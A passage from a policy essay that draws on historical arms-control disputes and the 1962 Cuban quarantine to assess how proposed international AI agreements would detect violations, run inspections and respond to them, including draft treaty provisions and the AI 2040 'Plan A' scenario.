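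Iklé doubted that democracies would respond reliably to violations. The injured country might value other policies more than punishing a past violation, and people around the world would soon forget it. Deterrence would require what he called a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

The radar dispute mostly supports his view. According to Krepon's Soviet sources, nobody choosing the site imagined that it would cause serious political trouble. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that the Reagan administration had publicly accused Moscow and then done nothing. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing two earlier agreements on long-range weapons, mainly because of Soviet violations. The United States stayed within the limits of the second, SALT II, until November, when it deployed one more bomber armed with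 cruise missiles. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, records that work on the radar continued anyway. This restorative response failed, but withholding a new treaty that Gorbachev wanted eventually worked.

The missile dispute supports Iklé more clearly. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that exposure had significantly harmed Russia and that Moscow could not pursue the programme unconstrained. A year later Russia reportedly deployed the missile. North Korea is a partial exception, since the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring about the 1994 agreement.

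Roberts found few cases by 2001 in which compliance was restored without a change of regime. But compliance disputes cannot show that detection alone never deters cheating, because they leave out governments that considered cheating and decided against it for fear of being caught.

### Fast procedures that governments rarely used

Some of these delays occurred even though faster procedures were available.

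| Procedure | Time limit | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | About 9 days from notice to the end of the inspection | None in at least the first 28 years |
| IAEA special inspection | No fixed limit | Romania invited one in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| Access to suspected sites under the Iran deal | 24 days | The parties never invoked it |
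| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days from a formal complaint | Once with effect, six years after the breach |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, which the accused member cannot refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours. The accused gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, must give some access to the site within 108 hours of the landing, and must then let the inspectors work for up to 84 hours. These periods add up to 204 hours, or eight and a half days. The accused may cover unrelated equipment and papers to protect secrets.

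No state asked for a challenge inspection, even when Western governments accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks malicious or incompetent and may face a challenge in return. Naming the site may also expose an informant. Governments preferred consultations and fact-finding missions, which were easier to arrange and less embarrassing if they failed.

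Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a procedure for restoring them, usually called *snapback*, that Russia and China could not block. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A dispute process lasting up to 35 days was meant to come first.

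Britain, France and Germany started the Iran nuclear deal's dispute process in January 2020 but did not complete it. That August the United States tried to restore UN sanctions through the deal's "snapback" procedure, but nearly all the other Security Council members said it had given up that right by leaving the deal. The three European countries filed their snapback complaint on 28 August 2025, after the June strikes on Iran and while inspectors were shut out of the bombed sites. Sanctions returned a month later, on schedule. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so even an automatic procedure did not settle the dispute.

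Sanctions returned 74 months after Iran's breach, and 73 of those months passed before anybody filed an effective complaint. The right to complain would have lapsed in October 2025, which helped to end the wait. The Europeans offered to extend that deadline if Iran restored access and resumed talks, so the right to reimpose sanctions also helped them bargain.

### Whether an AI treaty could afford such delays

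In Gan's model, a country that breaks an AI pause on the first day catches up in 12 months, and one that waits two years to cheat catches up in less than six. The shortest dispute in the table lasted 27 months. Even in the North Korean case, it took nine months to get from the first odd sample to a formal finding. That pace would leave three months to respond if a country cheated at the start of the pause, and would be too slow if it cheated after a year of compliance.

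The written deadlines in past agreements would be short enough for an AI treaty. A challenge inspection takes about nine days, and the full Iranian process, from dispute to sanctions, was supposed to take 65. Governments have accepted such limits before, so an AI treaty could adopt similar ones. But these deadlines start only when a government complains, so they would not shorten the years in which governments choose not to complain.

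A defender of the slow route would say that governments took years because waiting posed little danger. Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's arms control director, said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. Defense Secretary James Mattis thought the 9M729 missile would give Russia no "significant military advantage", and Wolfsthal doubted that a small number of the missiles mattered strategically. Krepon notes that an attacker could quickly destroy a radar like the one at Krasnoyarsk in a war.

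Waiting also had benefits. The United States and the Soviet Union kept the ABM Treaty, got rid of the radar and in 1991 signed a treaty cutting their long-range weapons. A quick American withdrawal in 1984 might have prevented all three. These disputes therefore show how long governments chose to take when little depended on speed. Governments might act faster if they believed a rival was months from a lasting advantage. Daley also argues that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other, and that a race that might give one side a permanent monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

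This is a good reason not to treat seven or eight years as a forecast. It is less reassuring in North Korea's case, because that violation mattered a great deal to its neighbours and still went unresolved. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violation and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's, because states have little reason to help punish a violation that does not endanger them.

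Governments would also have to recognise that an AI violation was urgent. By 1985 they could see that the Krasnoyarsk radar alone did not make a missile defence, and they had years to watch for the other parts. A training run somewhat above a legal limit might produce a slightly better model or one that speeds up all later research, and ministers might not know which until the run had finished. If they assumed the model would be only slightly better, they would have the same reasons to be patient as governments had over Krasnoyarsk, but much less time to discover that they were wrong.

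## The Cuban quarantine of 1962 as a response under a deadline

Governments facing a close deadline have sometimes acted much faster than they did over the Krasnoyarsk radar. In October 1962 American officials found that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a quarantine, under which the US Navy would turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. Two weeks after the discovery, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The quarantine was a middle rung on a response ladder, harsher than a protest and milder than an air strike.

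Kennedy had to respond to a hidden missile programme in Cuba before its builders finished it. Soviet officials had said they were sending Cuba only defensive weapons. However, no treaty banned the missiles, so Kennedy was not enforcing an agreement.

### From the first delivery to the settlement

*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023), a review of the scholarship, dates the first delivery of ballistic missiles to 9 September. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the middle of the island twice a month. In late August one strayed over Soviet territory, and on 8 September China shot down a Taiwanese U-2 with the type of anti-aircraft missile that Soviet crews were installing in Cuba. A group led by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, then restricted the flights to the edges of the island. Four of these restricted flights failed to detect the ballistic missiles.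 Reports from agents and refugees helped the CIA get flights over the middle restored, and on 14 October a U-2 photographed the missiles.

| Stage | Dates in 1962 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery to detection | 9 September to 14 October | 35 |
| Analysis of the photographs | 14 to 16 October | 2 |
| Secret deliberation | 16 to 22 October | 6 |
| Announcement to start of the quarantine | 22 to 24 October | 2 |
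| Quarantine to settlement | 24 to 28 October | 4 |
| Settlement to removal of the missiles | 28 October to 8 November | 11 |

Detection took 35 of the 49 days before the settlement. A direct flight on 15 September might have found the missiles a month sooner, and Morgan thinks an earlier discovery would have left more time for diplomacy. Bundy's group restricted the flights to avoid an incident, which left less time to respond.

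A military strike was still the favourite option in the White House on the evening of 17 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, a guide to the State Department's records of the crisis. By the 19th, most of the advisers thought a blockade was promising. In between, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House and defended the arms shipments without mentioning missiles, and Kennedy did not reveal that he knew about them. If the news had leaked on the first of the six days of secrecy, Kennedy would probably have had to choose while most of his advisers favoured an attack.

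### A deadline with several dates

On 16 October General Marshall Carter of the CIA told Kennedy that the missiles could be operational within two weeks, according to a transcript on Alpha History. Analysts revised the estimate repeatedly, from the *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) on 18 October to *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) on 28 October, both from the Office of the Historian. They distinguished medium-range missiles, which could fly about 1,900 km, from longer-range ones, which could fly about 4,100 km and reach almost any target in the United States.

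| Date of estimate | Medium-range missiles | Longer-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Perhaps ready within two weeks | Not yet identified |
| 18 October | 16 ready to fire within 18 hours of an order, and perhaps 32 within a week | 16 ready in December |
| 20 October | One site fully ready, the other three by 25 October or 1 November | Ready between 1 and 15 December |
| 27 October | Five of six sites fully ready | No change |
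| 28 October | All 24 launchers fully ready | Rapid construction, but no missiles seen |

The response window therefore closed in stages. Soviet crews could probably have fired some missiles in an emergency before Kennedy chose any response, so he was probably already too late to act before any missile was usable. He still had time to act before the complete force was ready, since he expected it to reach about fifty missiles in December.

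The Office of the Historian's *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation*, from 20 October, provided some evidence for the later date. At one site the crews had left their launchers and missiles bunched together in a field, which they were unlikely to do if they wanted to fire soon. They seemed to be building a complete force in an orderly way. The advisers who wanted an immediate attack based their argument on the earlier date.

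### Diplomacy, air strike, invasion or blockade

Charles Bohlen, the ambassador to France, argued for diplomacy. A private warning would have given Khrushchev a chance to back down quietly, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that it would also give Soviet crews time to finish the missile sites. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought the Soviets would demand more for a negotiated withdrawal than the United States could accept.

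Taylor and the Joint Chiefs wanted an air strike of 800 sorties. McNamara told the National Security Council (1962) on 20 October that it would kill several thousand Russians and destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. In Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), from 21 October, Taylor offers to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. But the known missiles were probably no more than 60 per cent of the total, so the strike would have destroyed only about 54 per cent of all the missiles (0.9 × 0.6). Officials thought there were about 48 on the island, so about 22 would have survived. Only 8 to 12 were operational that day, but nobody could promise that the bombers would hit those.

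Taylor, McNamara and the Air Force general who presented the plan all told Kennedy that a strike would inevitably lead to an invasion. According to the minutes of the next National Security Council meeting, the first 25,000 troops would land a week after the bombing began, and 90,000 would be ashore by the eighteenth day. So although the air strike could have begun within days, removing the missiles with any certainty would have taken weeks of war.

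McNamara proposed a blockade instead of a strike, to stop new deliveries while the two governments negotiated over the missiles already in place. He admitted that it would be slow, cause political trouble at home and perhaps make the United States look weak. Taylor thought it would also rule out a later strike. He argued on 19 October that a strike was "now or never", because the missiles would be operational within days, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He added on the 20th that Soviet crews would soon camouflage them.

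Several advisers tried to combine a blockade with an air strike by putting a time limit on the blockade. CIA Director John McCone wanted to tell the Soviet Union that it had 72 hours to dismantle the missiles before an air attack. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings*, McNamara favoured a five-day blockade followed by a strike, but by that afternoon he opposed any ultimatum as too risky. When Kennedy announced the quarantine on 22 October, he set no deadline.

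### Why Kennedy chose a quarantine

The quarantine was public, so other governments could judge it, and it did not begin with a surprise attack. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, feared that bombing without warning would look like Pearl Harbor. Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred the word "quarantine" because "blockade" would remind people of the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

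Kennedy could also tighten the quarantine. He began by blocking only offensive missile equipment, on the understanding that he could add all weapons later. Some advisers wanted to stop oil shipments at once, but he preferred to wait, possibly for a week. Rusk thought an oil embargo would suggest that the real aim was to overthrow Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader. That would have made the demand much harder for Khrushchev to meet.

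The quarantine left the next move to Khrushchev, who could turn his ships round without losing a soldier. An air strike would have forced him to choose between accepting thousands of deaths and retaliating, perhaps against West Berlin. Admiral George Anderson, the chief of the Navy, proposed a 24-hour grace period so that Moscow could send its captains instructions. But if a captain had sailed on, the decision would have returned to Kennedy, because a navy can stop a ship only by boarding it or firing on it. American intelligence predicted that Soviet ships would not force their way through, and on the afternoon of 24 October they began to turn back.

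Kennedy also expected the quarantine to help him choose his next step. He said he would know within 48 hours how the Soviet Union had reacted.

He was less clear about what would happen if the ships turned back and the missiles stayed. Morgan describes a study of the White House recordings by the sociologist David Gibson, who found that nobody could make the case that a blockade alone would get the missiles out. The advisers reached agreement partly because they stopped discussing some of the risks, including the risk of having to bomb missiles that had become operational in the meantime.

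### What stopping ships could not do

The quarantine prevented part of the deployment. The Soviet plan included 36 medium-range missiles and 24 longer-range ones. The longer-range missiles were still at sea when the quarantine began, and Khrushchev ordered them home, so 40 per cent of the planned missiles never reached Cuba.

The quarantine had no visible effect on the missiles already in Cuba. Photographs taken on 25 October showed no sign that the crews meant to stop work, according to an intelligence update in the records of the Office of the Historian. Three days later all 24 medium-range launchers were ready, and the crews had dispersed their equipment and improved their camouflage, much as Taylor had predicted. The threat on the island grew during the quarantine, and an air strike became harder to carry out.

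President Kennedy therefore added a threat of force, a deadline and a concession. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union did not, and that he wanted an answer within a day. The president had already offered a public promise not to invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy added in private that the United States would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months, though he refused to call this a trade.

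Kennedy knew that the fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey were obsolete. Most of his advisers opposed giving them up, so he told only a few advisers about the offer to withdraw the missiles and swore them to secrecy. Robert Kennedy crossed out the passage about the offer in his own report of his meeting with the Soviet ambassador. Khrushchev accepted the next morning.

The quarantine remained useful after the settlement. Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so American warships drew alongside the departing Soviet vessels and photographed the missiles on board. Kennedy also demanded the removal of Soviet IL-28 bombers, which Khrushchev resisted for more than two weeks. On 19 November American officials prepared to warn him of a longer and harsher quarantine. Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the bombers, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine. A few dozen bombers worried Kennedy much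 less than the missiles, so he could wait for the pressure to take effect.

### What the decision-makers did not know

On 20 October McNamara thought there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. Morgan puts the true number at about 43,000. The Soviet forces there had, or would soon have, 164 nuclear warheads, 104 of them for short-range tactical weapons meant mainly for use against an invasion. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), American intelligence never detected any of the warheads while they were in Cuba.

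Analysts sensibly assumed that the missiles aimed at American cities had warheads, but did not assume the same about the short-range weapons. On 26 October McCone showed Kennedy a photograph of a rocket launcher and pointed out that its rockets could be nuclear. Nobody pursued the matter. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned from a Soviet general that the short-range weapons did have nuclear warheads.

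Some of these warheads were for three cruise missiles near the American base at Guantánamo Bay. Moscow had kept the authority to use tactical nuclear weapons, but the cruise missile warheads had no security devices, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have launched one. Morgan thinks an American invasion would probably have led both sides to use nuclear weapons. The advisers who wanted to invade were right about the violation but greatly underestimated the harm an invasion could do.

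On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 against Khrushchev's orders, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. A deputy commander had given the order to fire while his superior was away. The Soviet officers expected an invasion at any moment and feared that the plane's photographs would help it. Kennedy had said he would answer such an attack by striking the site responsible, but he held back because Khrushchev had just offered a deal. His advisers did not know that the order had come from an officer in Cuba, and they could not understand why Moscow would negotiate and open fire on the same day.

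The Soviet Union had also sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American crews dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but there is no evidence that it reached the captains.

One of the submarines, B-59, surfaced on the night of 27 October with exhausted batteries and foul air. The National Security Archive (2022) describes what probably followed. American planes flew low over the submarine with searchlights and fired warning shots. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer with his equipment was blocking the ladder. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower and realised the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky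 back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Historians still dispute how close this came to a launch. Arkhipov was on the tower, but in his only known public account, a 1997 talk, he said merely that a captain in that position could have dived and used his weapons. He did not mention his own part. The crew members and fellow officers who confirm Savitsky's order did not hear the exchange on the tower, and the commanders' December 1962 report omits the incident.

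When the story became widely known in 2002, the Archive's director said "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Morgan thinks B-59 was not quite as close to firing as people once believed. Its frightened captain probably called for the torpedo, but nobody began to prepare it.

The quarantine and the accompanying submarine hunt brought the two navies into contact, and civilian leaders had trouble controlling the details. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) describes civilian officials working around the clock to keep military operations from starting a clash by accident. When McNamara went to ask how the Navy was carrying out its orders, Admiral Anderson lost his temper and told him it was none of his business, but after that McNamara got a briefing every half hour.

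### Whether the quarantine or luck deserves the credit

Kennedy's aides wrote the first histories of the crisis and credited his skill. According to Morgan, recent historians are more likely to see a lucky draw that was nearly a catastrophe.

The case for the quarantine is that it gave both leaders time to find out what the other would accept. On 16 October Kennedy did not know that Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of fifteen obsolete American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had wrongly assumed that Kennedy would tolerate missiles in Cuba, as he had tolerated the ones in Turkey. They learned each other's limits through an exchange of letters that an air strike on 23 October would probably have cut short.

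Those who stress luck can point to 27 October, when Soviet officers shot down a U-2 against orders, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Savitsky, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, lost his nerve. The quarantine did not prevent any of this. Savitsky was delayed by a signalling officer who happened to be standing on the ladder, which no one in Washington had planned for.

The two explanations are compatible, and the accidents may even have helped bring about the settlement. Morgan argues that Khrushchev was alarmed by the loss of the U-2 and by a letter in which Castro urged him to launch a nuclear attack if the United States invaded. He felt he was losing control, which made him keener to close the deal. So the pressure that persuaded him to settle also made an accident likely.

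A government therefore cannot safely maintain an intermediate measure such as a quarantine for long. As an illustration, if each day of confrontation carried a 2 per cent chance of an incident that led to war, the risk would be about 8 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴) over the four days between the start of the quarantine and the settlement, and about 45 per cent over a month. The quarantine was probably much safer than an air strike, partly because it was short.

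The deadline of 27 October kept the crisis short, but it was also dangerous. Morgan believes that Kennedy would have ordered air strikes and an invasion within days if Khrushchev had refused. Rusk's memoir suggests that Kennedy might have found another way out, since he had approved a plan for the UN to arrange for both sides to withdraw missiles. If so, the threat was partly a bluff, but Khrushchev accepted before it was tested.

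### New chips and chips already installed

Cutting off chip shipments to a suspected violator would resemble the quarantine. Governments could do it openly, tighten it in stages and lift it later, and nobody would die. But a violator that already had the chips it needed could carry on working, just as the Soviet crews could keep working on the missiles already in Cuba.

The effect of a shipment ban therefore depends on whether the violator already has what it needs. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need years to exceed the highest of the proposed limits on training runs, and a ban that kept the site from growing tenfold would work as the quarantine did against the longer-range missiles. Under the lower limits, the same chips could finish a forbidden run within about a month, so a ban on further shipments would make no difference.

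The Navy also had an easier task than a chip enforcer would have. Anderson knew the positions of 27 to 30 ships on their way to Cuba, and Cuba could not make its own missiles. Chips can travel by air, and even in 1962 Taylor doubted that a blockade could keep out warheads carried by plane. A country with its own chip factories would also have a domestic supply.

To deal with the missiles on the island, Kennedy had to threaten an attack. Cuba was a small country close to the American coast, and a Soviet general later judged that the Americans had a ten-to-one advantage in conventional forces there. A similar threat against data centres in China or the United States would be a threat to attack a nuclear power on its own territory. The private concession is easier to copy, provided that the accuser has something the other side wants and can do without it.

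The evidence in 1962 was also unusually clear. Kennedy said he had not acted sooner because he had only now obtained evidence that would convince the allies, and he sent CIA photographic experts to brief the leaders of France, West Germany and Britain. The photographs left several questions open, including how many missiles there were and whether they had warheads, but his advisers did not have to spend the six days debating whether there were any missiles. A photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. In the example of the undeclared site, ministers could spend the same six days arguing about whether anyone had broken the treaty, and the inspectors would still need two more weeks to find out.

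## Response ladders in proposed AI agreements

A treaty could shorten such arguments by settling in advance how soon an accused government must answer, who decides whether it broke the rules and what may happen next. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The November 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They want the ban to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

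The United States and China would lead the agreement. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would make the main decisions, and a technical body would monitor chips and research. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### From an accusation to a finding

Suppose the undeclared site in the opening example is in China and the United States makes the accusation. The table shows how the case would proceed under Articles X (inspections) and XI (disputes).

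| Step | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|
| China acknowledges the accusation | 36 hours |
| China explains what the site is | 5 days |
| The council decides whether to inspect | None |
| China lets the inspectors in | 24 hours after the council's decision |
| The inspectors finish and report | None |
| The council decides whether China broke the agreement | None |
| The council chooses a remedy, and governments carry it out | None |

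The stated deadlines add up to six days, or seven and a half if the five days begin only when China acknowledges the accusation. The United States could skip the first two steps by asking for an inspection at once, as Article X allows. The only fixed delay would then be the 24 hours before the inspectors go in.

Scher and colleagues set the five-day limit at half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply, and they think it may still be too long. They hope the procedure is quick enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. But the ruling has no deadline. If the council deliberated for six days, as Kennedy's advisers did, and the inspectors needed three weeks, they would finish about 33 days after the accusation, far too late for a run with only ten days left.

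The inspectors might need much less than three weeks, because under the 16-chip limit they could establish a violation by counting chips, without working out what the chips had been doing. A day's warning would give the operators time to delete files or send a copy of the model elsewhere, but hardly enough to remove thousands of chips. Officials may watch the site during those 24 hours and search any vehicle that leaves.

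The council must find a violation before it can order more monitoring, make China give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend *Protective Actions*, the draft's term for measures that include sabotage and military strikes. Articles X to XII do not provide for a temporary halt to the suspected run while the inspectors work.

### An inspection that the accused may be able to block

A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the council. Articles X to XII don't remove an accused member's vote, so China could probably block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

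China might consent anyway, since a refusal would look like guilt and strengthen the American case for using force. The United States would also have other evidence, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both countries and each would keep gathering its own intelligence. Even so, a Chinese government with nothing to hide about AI might refuse because the building contained military secrets.

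The consensus rule would cause less trouble if the accused were a third country with no seat on the council, because the United States and China could then agree within hours. The procedure is therefore better suited to policing other countries than to settling a dispute between those two, whose conflict would be the most dangerous.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. Its 15-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, approves challenge inspections by majority, so no country could block one alone. But the United States and China might not sign a treaty under which other countries could outvote them on access to their own territory. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council partly because it reflects where power lies.

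Article X also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory, unless the council agrees to change the number. The limit protects governments from harassment and spying, and is generous compared with the seven inspections that Washington wanted in the test-ban talks of 1963. But hidden data centres may be hard to tell from ordinary buildings. If each tip had a 5 per cent chance of being right, 20 visits would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. A violator could lower those odds with decoys. If governments had used up the visits by September, they would have to ignore later suspicions or act on them without checking.

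### What Protective Actions would allow

Article XII lets any party use force without the council's approval if it judges that there is "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to try. The party can sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or destroy hardware in a military strike. In a dispute between the United States and China, an inspection would therefore be harder to authorise than a military strike.

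The evidence standard has a similar fault. An inspection requires "credible information", which is almost the same wording as the standard for a strike. In the earlier worked example, a query needed a 5 per cent probability of a violation and a strike needed 77 per cent. Officials could honestly describe evidence of either strength as credible.

The evidence must also show that the activity is aimed at superintelligence. This should protect a government that has only trained a somewhat oversized model, but purpose is hard to judge from outside. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. The related draft avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorised development above its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. This is easier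 to apply, but it would cover an unauthorised run the size of the one behind DeepSeek's R1, which used about four times the permitted computation.

Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort. Governments should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Sanctions take months and a forbidden training run may take weeks, so a government could describe almost any serious violation as time-sensitive. The listed measures also don't include inspection, which is the step most likely to reveal a false accusation, although the wording allows other measures.

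Scher and colleagues base the right to act on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack. Their draft calls such action pre-emptive, but most of it would be preventive, meaning that it would be taken before an attack was imminent. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, which Israel had claimed was self-defence.

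Some other clauses would probably make an attack less likely to spread. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and may not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. It must also publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The statement would help the victim see that the attack was limited and let other governments judge the reasons given. But publicity may also make it harder for the victim to let the attack pass. Syria may have let the 2007 raid on its reactor pass partly because Israel said nothing. The draft lets an attacker delay the statement until security permits, so a saboteur could stay silent for a while.

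The promise not to retaliate is harder to assess. Parties agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. If an attack were justified and the victim kept its promise, this clause could prevent a war. But it also reduces what an attacker stands to lose. In the first-strike model, halving that loss led a party to strike first at a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, down from 40 per cent.

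The promise covers only attacks that meet the article's conditions, so a government that believed itself innocent would feel free to retaliate. Countries outside the agreement could also be targets, and they have made no such promise.

A country attacked by mistake would also find it hard to end the attack. The attacker must stop if the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, if the target verifiably gives up its chips, or if the attacker decides that the threat is over. A country with no forbidden chips cannot surrender them, so it depends on the coalition's certification or the attacker's judgment. Iraq was in a similar position in 2003, when it could not account for weapons material it no longer had.

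The council reviews every Protective Action afterwards and can penalise one that was unnecessary or disproportionate. If it decides by consensus, an attacker with a seat on the council could block the finding. The article provides no compensation for the victim.

### Why the draft states the threat openly

Arms control treaties usually leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think their proposed agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when governments know what they are risking. They particularly want to deter leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. They also argue that stating in the agreement when force is acceptable can restrain its use, and that no agreement can prevent a government from doing what it believes its security requires.

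The argument about deterrence fits the record of compliance disputes, in which violators often expected little to happen. The argument about restraint is partly convincing. Governments attacked Iraq, Syria and Iran without any such clause, so leaving it out would not prevent attacks. But Article XII permits an attack as well as warning of one. A government that wanted to attack for other reasons could cite it, and would be the first to judge its own evidence.

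The treaty could state the threat of force but allow its use only after the accused had refused an inspection or inspectors had found a violation. This would keep most of the threat's benefit. A government might still attack sooner in an emergency, but it would lose the treaty's protection against reprisals, so it would have a reason to be sure of the violation first.

### Answering a violation by suspending one's own limits

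Baker and colleagues list reciprocal non-compliance among the possible responses. The injured party stops observing the limit that its rival has broken, preferably to the same extent. If China trained one model at twice the permitted size, the United States could do the same. This response harms nobody directly, requires no access to Chinese territory, and is restorative in Iklé's sense.

Matching a suspected violation with an equivalent training run can lead to escalation if the suspicion was a false alarm. The accused party has kept the agreement and now sees the accuser break it openly. If it responds in kind, the accuser takes that as confirmation, and the two may keep copying each other although neither meant to cheat. The treaty could reduce this danger by allowing only one matching run, followed by a return to the limits. Matching is also a poor remedy if the forbidden models are themselves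 dangerous, because it adds another dangerous model.

The only response in Gan's model is to end one's own pause altogether. This goes further, and the threat may not be believable while a race remains very dangerous.

The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for neither response. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and during that time it must remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Even then, it could still be subject to Protective Actions. Finke recommends four months' notice. Finke is concerned about a rival getting ahead, while Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it, so a second project would only add to the danger.

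On that view the rule makes sense, but it leaves an injured government with few peaceful options. If sanctions failed, Article XV would forbid it to restart its own programme, even though Article XII would allow it to bomb its rival's. It might appeal to general treaty law, which lets a state suspend a treaty after another party seriously breaches it, but the accused state would deny the breach.

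Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving may not hold, since UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

### Plan A's threat to destroy both sides' data centres

*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, an American–Chinese deal called Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal pauses improvements in AI software but lets the stock of chips keep growing.

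Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how the United States and China would enforce the Plan A agreement. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted messages. If China detected an American violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

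The plan has very few responses between a complaint and destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on an online forum, quotes a passage set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after release. American regulators think this is unsafe, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until both agree to ban it. The critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and argues that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy without agreed ways to settle such disputes.

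One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thought open research and the threat of destruction would still be better than no deal. That may be true once the deal exists, but governments would have to accept the risks before they got the benefits.

Forethought doubts that either side could detect a violation and respond in time. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By then, even the six days of fixed deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be much too long. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the AI Futures Project expects a secret Chinese programme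 to fail if verification works as planned. But Forethought notes that a violator might have millions of AI systems looking for weaknesses in the verification.

The main concern in the scenario is that the injured country would choose not to respond. If the United States cheated, China could join the race or destroy the American data centres and lose its own. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States, but after mutual destruction both would rely on stored chips, and China would have only a tenth as much. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the violator could rebuild quickly, so most of the physical economy would be at stake. China would carry out the threat only if it still believed that the American project might destroy everyone.

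Plan A also differs from nuclear deterrence here, because nuclear threats succeed if nobody fires, while Plan A needs each country to be willing to strike first once it detects cheating. The forum critique adds that a missile launch is easy to recognise, and compares an AI alarm to learning of a nuclear attack from a panel of experts known for disagreeing.

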